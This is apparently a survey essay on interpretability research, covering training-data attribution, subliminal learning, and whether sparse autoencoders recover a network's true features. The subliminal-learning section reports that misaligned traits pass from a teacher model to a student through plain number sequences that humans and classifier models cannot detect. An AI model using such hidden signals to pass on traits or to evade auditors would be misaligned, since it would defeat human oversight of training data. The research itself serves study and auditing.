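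The largest losses were mostly on patterns that the models had barely learned, including one on which their accuracy was only 31%. Since the test sentences came from templates, some of these losses may reflect changes in how the models respond to the templates rather than to the grammar. Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how many direct examples got past their filters. Even so, the comparison with random deletion in five models is much stronger evidence of causation than the training sentences' resemblance to the pattern.

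### Facts and procedures in larger models

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured separately whether training passages influenced an 8-billion-parameter model and whether they contained the facts being traced. They introduced TrackStar, a method that compares gradients after correcting for curvature and scaling them to equal length. They used it to search all 365 million training passages for 5,415 facts.

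To measure content, they took the rank of the first passage that stated the fact and averaged 1/rank over the facts, so a method that always put such a passage first would score 1. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages retrieved for a fact, and averaged the rise in the probability of the correct answer. They also ran both tests on a smaller set of Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they stated.

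| Passages searched | Selection | Content score | Rise in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Labelled as stating the fact | – | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| All training data | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| All training data | TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but one more training step on the passages TrackStar found raised the fact's probability more. Those passages even had a larger effect than sentences known to state the fact. This doesn't show that such sentences mattered less during pretraining, because a finished model may already have learned all it could from them, in which case one more step would change little. The test also favors TrackStar, since gradient similarity roughly predicts the effect of one more step.

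TrackStar's top passages show several ways that text can influence an answer without stating it. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other top passages were probably noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics when the question was where Cadillac was founded. TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer.

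It is less clear what content would be relevant to reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones per model. In the 500 most influential documents for each question, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones for the smaller model, and to 30% and none for the larger model.

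The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed a method instead. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or a formula for calculating slopes. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Whether an example contains what the model learned therefore depends on how one describes what it learned. These documents contain a way to calculate slopes, but not the slope of one particular line.

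The 5 million documents were only a sample, so it may have missed influential documents that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in sampled documents that were not among the top 500. They also tried control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and the influence scores for these were mostly uncorrelated. They could not retrain the large models to check the rankings, but the small arithmetic models that failed without worked examples provide some support from retraining.

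### A preference for owls learned from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case in which the training data, unlike the code for calculating slopes, has no apparent connection to what the model learns. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except plain numbers and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the result. The student came to name owls as its favourite animal much more often than a student trained on numbers the model wrote without being told it loved owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. Neither Cloud and colleagues nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably detect the traits in the data.

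A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its output on number tasks is a + b, its preference for owls is b, and both parameters start at 0. Teaching this model, the teacher, to love owls raises b to 1, which also raises its output on number tasks to 1. A student that starts from the same point and learns to match that output by gradient descent raises a and b equally, ending with both at 0.5. It now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although no training example involved owls. If a different student's output on number tasks were a − b, the same training would end with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, and the student would dislike owls.

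The same reasoning applies to networks. Let t be the small change that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of slopes of the original model's outputs on the number tasks with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt. If the student minimizes half the squared difference with learning rate η, its first step is ηJᵀJt, and the dot product of this step with t is

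η × (length of Jt)²

This is never negative, so, to first order, imitating the teacher on any task moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to t. If the student starts from a different model, its slopes differ from the teacher's and the dot product can have either sign. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. Their experimental results seemed consistent with it, since numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. The version published in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widens the condition slightly to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

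The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough, but not whether it is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by varying how the teacher's and student's base models had been pretrained. For each pairing, they trained many students under different settings and counted how many preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives their results for models with 160 million parameters. The gain is the rise in the probability of naming the animal, compared with a matched control.

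| Teacher's and student's base models | Students above every control | Median gain among these (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

In every row, far more students exceeded the controls than chance would explain. The trait also passed between models of different sizes and architectures, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, but sharing the whole model makes the effect much stronger. The strongest transfer between different models of this size often came after long fine-tuning that also made the students worse at predicting text, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

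Tang and colleagues also tested whether the signal lay in how often each number appeared. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then built new sequences by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. In the 160-million-parameter models, the new sequences passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the originals did. In four larger models from another family, they passed on only 5% to 36% as much, so most of the signal in those models probably depended on something else, such as the order of the numbers.

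In the causal sense, the students learned their preference from the number sequences, since students trained on an unbiased model's numbers did not acquire it. But where the signal is in how often numbers appear, it is a property of the whole dataset. One sequence containing 87 is not enough to tell whether 87 is unusually common, and deleting that sequence would hardly change the frequencies. The relevant comparison is with a dataset in which all the teacher's numbers are replaced by an unbiased model's. In the content sense, nothing in the students' data is about owls. The only text that mentions owls is the instruction to the teacher, which the students never saw. An investigator would learn more from a record of where the numbers came from than from a ranking of the sequences.

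Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the signal comes from accidental connections in the network's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the trait were carried by meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This supports accidental connections as one route, but they can't easily explain transfer between models with different architectures. Some of the signal therefore probably comes from associations that different models share.

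Even knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough to tell what the student learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on a teacher's outputs changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as colours or animals. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, the probability of another answer rose proportionally more than that of the teacher's trait. For example, numbers from a teacher that loved emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". An auditor who tested only for emerald might underestimate what the student had learned from the data.

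### Attribution errors and unexpected causes

When a method ranks a seemingly irrelevant example highly, the score may be wrong, or the example may be a real but unexpected cause. Dai and colleagues suggest testing methods on grammar because linguistics gives independent reasons to expect some sentences to help. There is no comparable theory of which texts should help a model answer a factual question correctly without stating the answer. But a theory can't settle every case. For example, number sequences can cause a model to prefer owls, though they would look irrelevant under any theory of animals.

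A known flaw in an attribution method can make error the more likely explanation for irrelevant results. In *Under the Influence*, 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The method scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Without that scaling, Chang and colleagues often retrieved long, irrelevant passages, because these tend to have large gradients. The kind of irrelevant text retrieved therefore depends on whether the gradients are scaled. The measured behaviour can also be too broad. Concept Influence is meant to correct this by tracing a concept inside the model instead of the loss on an answer.

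Retraining is a more direct test, but as with any group deletion, some of the 60,000 sentences that Dai and colleagues deleted may have contributed nothing. Retraining without only the sentences that share no structure with the pattern, and comparing the result with a random deletion of the same size, would show whether those sentences matter. Deleting a single passage, such as the podcast advertisement, would probably have too small an effect to distinguish from that of retraining with a new random seed.

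If the odd examples are causes, we may have misdescribed what the model learned. Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers that their model got wrong. Most of the influential passages matched part of the question or answer without supporting the wrong answer, which suggests that the model was often guessing from names and common associations. It may have reached some of its correct answers the same way. In the composer example, a researcher could ask the model about an invented person with a similar surname. If it answers "Hungary" again, it has probably learned to associate similar surnames with Hungary, and the pages about other people do contain that association.

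## Whether a network has one true set of features

If the model in the composer example associates certain surnames with Hungary, its activations must differ between those surnames and others. One researcher might report that the model learned a "Hungarian surname" feature, while another could analyse the same activations and find two features that are active together, one for surnames and one for Central Europe.

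### Features as directions

Most work on features assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features as directions and that activations are weighted sums of those directions. For any one input, nearly all the weights are zero. This sparsity lets a network represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, and they interfere little as long as only a few are active at once.

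*The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks represent some features as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent all features this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both. For example, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. But other researchers found that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle and numbers as points on a spiral, which contradicts the strong hypothesis. The circle lies in a plane where no pair of axes is more natural than any other.

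Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on how a researcher describes it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead labeled the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

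### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder takes a network's activations x and computes a list of coefficients z, one for each feature in its dictionary. It then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

rebuilt x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + a constant

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, the constant and the directions d to minimize

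squared distance between x and rebuilt x + λ × sum of the coefficients

The second term pushes most coefficients to zero. It uses their sum because a count of the non-zero coefficients, though more direct, changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the sum also shrinks the coefficients that remain, and that an autoencoder could reduce it just by making its directions longer. Researchers therefore fix every direction's length at 1. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input.

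The researcher chooses the dictionary size, m, and either λ or k. The dictionary size is often at least 32 times the number of dimensions in the activations.

### What would make a set of features true

A set of features could be true in the sense that the network's later layers use them in their computations. It could also be true in the sense that each feature matches a real category in the world, such as dogs. Or "true" could mean only that every run of the procedure for finding features recovers the same set. A set can be true in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a network could rely on a quantity that matches no human category, and every run could recover directions that the network doesn't use.

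Realists hold that a network has one correct list of features and that good enough tools will find it. Paulo and Belrose think this assumption underlies the hope of listing every feature in a model to check, for instance, that it will never lie. Smith calls a version of it the strong feature hypothesis, which combines the strong linear hypothesis with the claim that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. He suspected that few researchers would defend it if it were stated explicitly, but thought many research plans depended on it. He read a July 2024 piece by Olah and colleagues as an outright statement of the hypothesis. In a later review of his post, he wrote that this "SAE realism" had once been extremely widespread but had become much less so.

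Smith objects that the world can be divided into simple concepts in more than one way. "Dog," for example, could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds. He adds that a network might keep an internal counter, like the one in a program's loop, that matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. He also argues that a network can follow a rule without containing a feature for it, as a chess program might move knights correctly without representing the rule for knights anywhere.

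The argument about dogs is an objection to the view that features are true of the world. The counterargument shows only that some features may be hard to interpret, so a realist about the features the network uses can accept it. The chess example is a stronger objection to this kind of realism, because even a complete list of features would leave out some of what the network has learned.

Pragmatists judge a set of features by what they can do with it. Paulo and Belrose describe an autoencoder's output as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep whichever suits the task. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to a pragmatic approach that measures progress on proxy tasks. Smith, who worked on that team when he wrote his post, thinks autoencoders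 are more useful for exploration than for finding a network's true variables.

### Why activations alone don't determine the features

Put the activations for many inputs in the rows of a matrix X. If C holds the coefficients and D the feature directions, the linear hypothesis says that X = CD. But for any invertible matrix R,

CD = (CR)(R⁻¹D)

so the directions R⁻¹D with the coefficients CR rebuild exactly the same activations. There are infinitely many such matrices, and something other than accurate reconstruction has to choose between them. Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity.

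Sparsity narrows the choice of features but may not leave only one possible set. Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations and three inputs give the points (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

| Point | Coefficients on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Coefficients on (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 and 2 | −2 and 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Non-zero coefficients | 4 | 4 |

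Most other pairs of directions need six non-zero coefficients, so sparsity rules them out. Counting non-zero coefficients can't separate these two bases, but banning negative coefficients can, because the second basis needs a −2 to reach (0, 2). Penalizing the total size of the coefficients also favours the first basis, whose total is 6, compared with 7 for the second, or about 8.2 when both directions have length 1.

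Both rules are choices about what should count as a feature. A ban on negative coefficients makes sense if features are either present or absent, like a mention of a bridge. It makes less sense for opposites such as hot and cold, which a network could represent with one direction and its reverse. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) allow negative coefficients, partly because autoencoders without them often learn two features pointing in opposite directions.

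The preferred answer also changes if the dictionary can hold three directions. With (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each point needs one coefficient, for a total of three. The total size of the coefficients also falls, to about 5.4 when each direction has length 1. Both rules now select a dictionary that includes (1, 1), even if that point is an input in which the other two features happen to occur together.

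A larger dictionary creates another ambiguity. Even if the directions are fixed as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the point (3, 1) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). Both sums use two positive coefficients, so counting coefficients doesn't show which features are active.

The rest of the network might show which basis the network uses. For a point (x, y), the coefficients are x and y in the first basis, and x − y and y in the second. If the next layer uses x − y and never x alone, that is a reason to say the network uses the second basis. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* calls for a test of this general kind, in which true features are a property of the network's weights and can be recognized without the full dataset. But one part of a network may use x while another uses x − y, in which case the network uses more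 than one basis.

### What changes with the seed

The order of features in an autoencoder's dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to match features before they can compare autoencoders trained with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature with exactly one partner and maximizes the average similarity of the paired directions. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the directions that rebuild the activations and those that detect the feature.

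Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30% of their features by this standard, as mentioned earlier. Two smaller ones for the language model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. Larger dictionaries and more active features lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. The unshared features were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the autoencoder trained from another seed responded to characters inside longer words.

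Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the starting weights. On average, a feature had about a 0.75 chance of having a counterpart in another run. This is also the share of features expected to have a counterpart in a second run, so it is roughly comparable to the 30% and 42%. The difference probably comes partly from the smaller dictionary and partly from the matching rule, which ignored the directions that detect the features.

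Both rules are lenient. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows matched features to be up to about 46 degrees apart. In the worked example, (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so the rule would treat the two bases in the table as the same. Matches this close almost never occur by chance among thousands of features in hundreds of dimensions, but matched features can still differ substantially.

Individual features varied widely around the average of 0.75. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. To compare how much the two groups mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random features from each, taking four times as many unstable ones because those were less active. Removing stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more. Automatic descriptions of unstable features more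 often mentioned fragments of words, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

Training the autoencoder for longer reduced the unstable share to about 8% after 10 billion tokens, but the type of autoencoder had a larger effect.

| Autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
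| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible design rebuilt the activations least accurately, so a researcher can't simply prefer whichever design agrees with itself most.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but the space they span together largely did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in artificial data with 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also found the plane, but divided it into different features with each seed, and features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

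This suggests that some disagreements between seeds are like the choice between the two bases in the table, which describe the same space with different axes. In GPT-2, though, the shared space is large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the full number of dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features. Even a random space of that size would contain about 60% of any direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that every unstable feature arises this way.

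### What changes with the size of the dictionary

A realist could accept that features vary somewhat between random seeds and still expect larger dictionaries to approach the correct list. Leask and colleagues tested this by training eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones).

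To test whether a smaller autoencoder's features were complete, the researchers inserted features from a larger one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller autoencoder had been missing something. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". This is compatible with the network having one true set of features, since a small autoencoder may not have room for all of them.

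The other features in larger dictionaries are more of a problem for realists. Some were finer versions of a single feature in a smaller dictionary, but others resembled several features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it can represent a blue square with a single feature. Training for sparsity favours this, just as it favoured adding (1, 1) in the worked example. Smith notes that, at the extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every input it has seen.

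Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

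These parts aren't necessarily more fundamental than the whole. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and, like the first, it was trained to favour sparse descriptions. Still, the experiment shows that large dictionaries contain features that can be described in terms of others, so a feature isn't atomic just because it is in the dictionary.

A realist might argue that "mathematics", "algebra" and "geometry" can all be true features at different levels of detail, and that a larger dictionary reveals more levels, but this would require features to split in an orderly way. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that such hierarchies do not split robustly. In one known failure, a general feature for words starting with L stops responding to "lion" once the dictionary has a feature for that word. This exception results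 from which other features are in the dictionary rather than from what the general feature means.

### Removing the same feature under another seed

Two features can point the same way but respond to different inputs, so matching directions may not be enough. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features do the same thing in two image-processing networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature found under one seed from a layer's activations, ran the later layers and recorded the change in the output. He then restored the activations, removed the feature's match from another seed, and compared the two changes:

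error = squared distance between the two changes ÷ squared size of the first change

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a second change half as large as the first and in the same direction would just pass. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. He called a match strong if both its detecting and its rebuilding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Network and layer | Dictionary size | Average active features | Strong matches | Pairs that passed |
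|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pair passed when one autoencoder had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, so the matches reflect something that two independent runs share. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed, so studies that compare only directions may overstate how much two dictionaries agree. The pass rate was lowest where the autoencoder was least sparse, although the settings also differed in other ways.

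Failed pairs might share a space that the two runs had divided differently. To check, Li tried to imitate the removed feature with a weighted combination of all the features from the second run. This raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 at layer 6 of DINOv2, and by less than 5% in the other settings. Evidently, two dictionaries can share a space of directions without one being able to reproduce what a feature in the other does. But Li's networks process images, so this doesn't directly test Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation for GPT-2.

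Passing the test is also limited evidence that the network uses a feature. Li could predict nearly every result without running the later layers, by checking whether the two features added almost the same vectors to the layer where he removed them. This rule was wrong for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in any setting. A pass therefore mostly shows that two autoencoders picked out the same piece of the activations. Removing the same piece would affect the later layers similarly even if it combined several quantities that those layers read separately.

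### Designing autoencoders that agree

Stronger assumptions might determine the features if the usual ones don't. Nelson and colleagues define an autoencoder as nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would produce nearly the same directions and coefficients, apart from differences in order and sign. They prove that agreement on directions doesn't guarantee agreement on coefficients. With some dictionaries, two autoencoders can rebuild the data equally well while activating different features, as with the two ways of writing (3, 1).

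They also prove that two autoencoders will nearly agree under certain conditions:

- Both rebuild the activations with little error.
- Features that are active for any two inputs are close to being at right angles.
- Features occur in varied enough combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- The coefficients vary enough within each combination.

If two features always occur together, activations contain no information about how to separate them. The guaranteed limit on disagreement approaches zero as the reconstruction error approaches zero. While checking the proof by computer, Nelson and colleagues found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

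They then changed the standard TopK design in three steps. They allowed negative coefficients, added a penalty for overlap between features that could be active together, and replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its coefficients over several rounds. The table shows the average cosine similarity of matched directions and the overlap in active features, again measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either).

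| Design | Directions, artificial data | Active features, artificial data | Directions, Pythia 160M | Active features, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the improved encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Different runs of the full design matched almost perfectly on artificial data built from a known set of independent random directions. On the language model, they matched less closely than runs of the standard design, even though the full design reconstructed the activations more accurately. Allowing negative coefficients gave the best match on the language model, with an overlap of 0.631. That means about 31 of the 40 features active at a time match between runs, compared with about 23 for TopK.

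Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement comes mostly from the difficulty of training. The real activations may also fail to meet the theorem's conditions, since the reconstruction errors were well above zero. In either case, the results on artificial data show that a procedure can recover a unique set of features when the data were built from one, but they don't establish whether a language model's activations are built that way.

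### Why agreement between runs is not truth

Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as necessary for recovering true features. It isn't sufficient, because runs that share a bias can agree on something false. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, has no random seed, so it always gives (1, −1) first for the three points in the worked example. That direction belongs to neither basis in the table. An autoencoder that has three features but can use only one at a time must learn (1, 1) as a feature to rebuild the points perfectly. If the data came from two features that sometimes occur together, every successful run would make the same mistake.

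Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that when the number of active features is too low, the autoencoder mixes features that tend to occur together. Since researchers normally use the same number for every seed, comparing seeds would not reveal this error.

Sparse autoencoders also share a bias toward common features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7–9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common. Two runs could therefore agree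 on the common features while both missed the rest.

Runs can also agree because they started from the same random values. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains another group's success in matching features between layers. An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues makes this more plausible. They trained autoencoders whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing a model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. An autoencoder can evidently do well on standard tests without moving far from where it started.

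An interpretable feature isn't necessarily one the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found similarly interpretable features in trained language models and in ones with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found that reproducibility does distinguish the two. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of features could still score highly. This is good evidence that the trained GPT-2's stable features reflect something it learned, but it doesn't show that each one is a separate quantity in the network's computation. A consistent bias in the method for finding features could combine or divide what the network learned in the same way every time.

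Realism could be true even if runs disagree. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data had exactly one true set of features, and most autoencoders still failed to find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the training loss. Each run might also find a different part of one very large true set. In that case, adding more runs should eventually leave few features that appear in only one. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's features still had no match in any other run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero. This counts against the idea that runs find different parts of one large set, although nine runs are too few to show where the curve ends.

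Anyone who holds that a network has one true set of features therefore needs evidence beyond the activations themselves. This evidence could come from how later layers use the activations, or from how the network learned, which dictionaries built from training gradients draw on.

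## Whether training data can fix the set of features

Activations alone don't settle whether the model in the composer example has one "Hungarian surname" feature or two features, one for surnames and one for Central Europe. Its training data might. If one group of documents taught it about surnames and a different group taught it about Central Europe, that looks like a reason to count two features. The general argument runs as follows:

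1. A network's features are what groups of training examples jointly teach it.
2. Attribution measures what training examples teach.
3. So attribution can pick out the network's true features.

*Structural Inference* (2025) supports a view of this kind with a definition from physics. A system's internal structure is defined as whatever causes the patterns in its responses to outside disturbances. For a neural network, the disturbances are changes in the training data.

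Attribution scores alone can't determine which features a model learned, because many sets of features are compatible with the same scores. This would be true even if each group of training examples taught only one thing and the scores were exact. But one group can teach several things at once, and scores for single examples can miss what a whole group teaches.

### What the influence matrix leaves open

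The influence scores form a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each training example. Suppose we train a model on three examples and test it with three queries.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic query | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| List-writing query | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Query that needs both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, so two features are enough to rebuild the whole matrix:

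influence matrix = (how much each query uses each feature) × (how much each example teaches each feature)

This is a low-rank factorisation, and different pairs of features can work equally well. The obvious pair is arithmetic and list-writing. Another is a general skill that helps with both tasks and a contrast that helps with arithmetic at the expense of lists.

| | Arithmetic and lists | General skill and contrast |
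|---|---|---|
| How much examples 1, 2 and 3 teach the first feature | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| How much they teach the second | 0, 2, 1 | 2, −2, 0 |
| How much the three queries use the first feature | 1, 0, 1 | ½, ½, 1 |
| How much they use the second | 0, 1, 1 | ½, −½, 0 |

In the second basis, the arithmetic query's score for example 1 is ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2, the correct value. Infinitely many such pairs exist, for the same algebraic reason that activations have infinitely many bases.

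More accurate attribution can't help choose between the two bases. If the effects of examples are additive, deleting examples 1 and 3 lowers the arithmetic query's result by 3, and both bases predict that drop. They make the same prediction for every deletion and every query in the matrix, so retraining can confirm all the scores without giving evidence for one basis over the other.

The matrix rules out some features. In any two-feature factorisation, example 3's contribution to a feature must be halfway between those of examples 1 and 2, so no feature can come from example 3 alone. The scores therefore fix the subspace of all combinations of the two features, but not which pair of features to use as its axes.

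Choosing axes requires another rule. One option is sparsity, which means choosing features that few examples teach and few queries use. The table has 8 non-zero numbers for arithmetic and lists, 10 for the other pair, and more than 8 for any remaining pair. But if the rule only requires that few examples teach each feature, three pairs tie with 4 non-zero numbers each.

Another rule requires the features to be at right angles on both sides of the factorisation. The standard method for this, the singular value decomposition, gives the general skill and the contrast here. So two reasonable rules produce different features from the same exact scores. The second rule also depends on units. Multiplying the arithmetic query's row by three changes the first feature from (2, 2, 2) to about (2, 0.33, 1.16), which is close to arithmetic alone.

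### Splitting training gradients into sparse parts

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applies the sparsity rule to a real model. The method works directly with the gradients of the training examples, without queries. If many examples move the parameters in a common direction, that direction is a candidate for something the model learns from them jointly.

The model was Gemma-3 4B, an open language model fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Fine-tuning adjusted only 2.2 million added parameters. For each pair, Rosser computed the gradient, compressed it to 6,800 numbers with EK-FAC, corrected for curvature and scaled the result to unit length. A dictionary-learning program then rewrote each gradient as a weighted sum of a few directions, or atoms, from a dictionary of 500:

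gradient of an example ≈ sum of (weight × atom), with most weights zero

This resembles a sparse autoencoder's decomposition, but it applies to gradients from all the adjusted layers instead of the activations of one layer.

Rosser measured each atom's coherence by taking the 20 examples that used it most and averaging the cosine similarities between their original gradients. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. The top five corresponded to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. The atoms generally grouped examples by the kind of task, not by subject. Rosser describes most of the other 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures.

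The result depends on the penalty that makes the weights sparse.

| Sparsity penalty | Typical examples per atom | Atoms with coherence above 0.5 | Atoms with coherence above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2,500 | 3 | about 20 |
| 0.1 | about 100 | 5 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest penalty blended unrelated patterns, and the highest set every weight to zero. Rosser had a good reason to use a penalty of 0.1, but both that choice and the data explain why a typical atom covers about 100 examples. The dictionary also has no single level of detail. Three of the 50 most coherent atoms concern grammar correction and five concern writing code.

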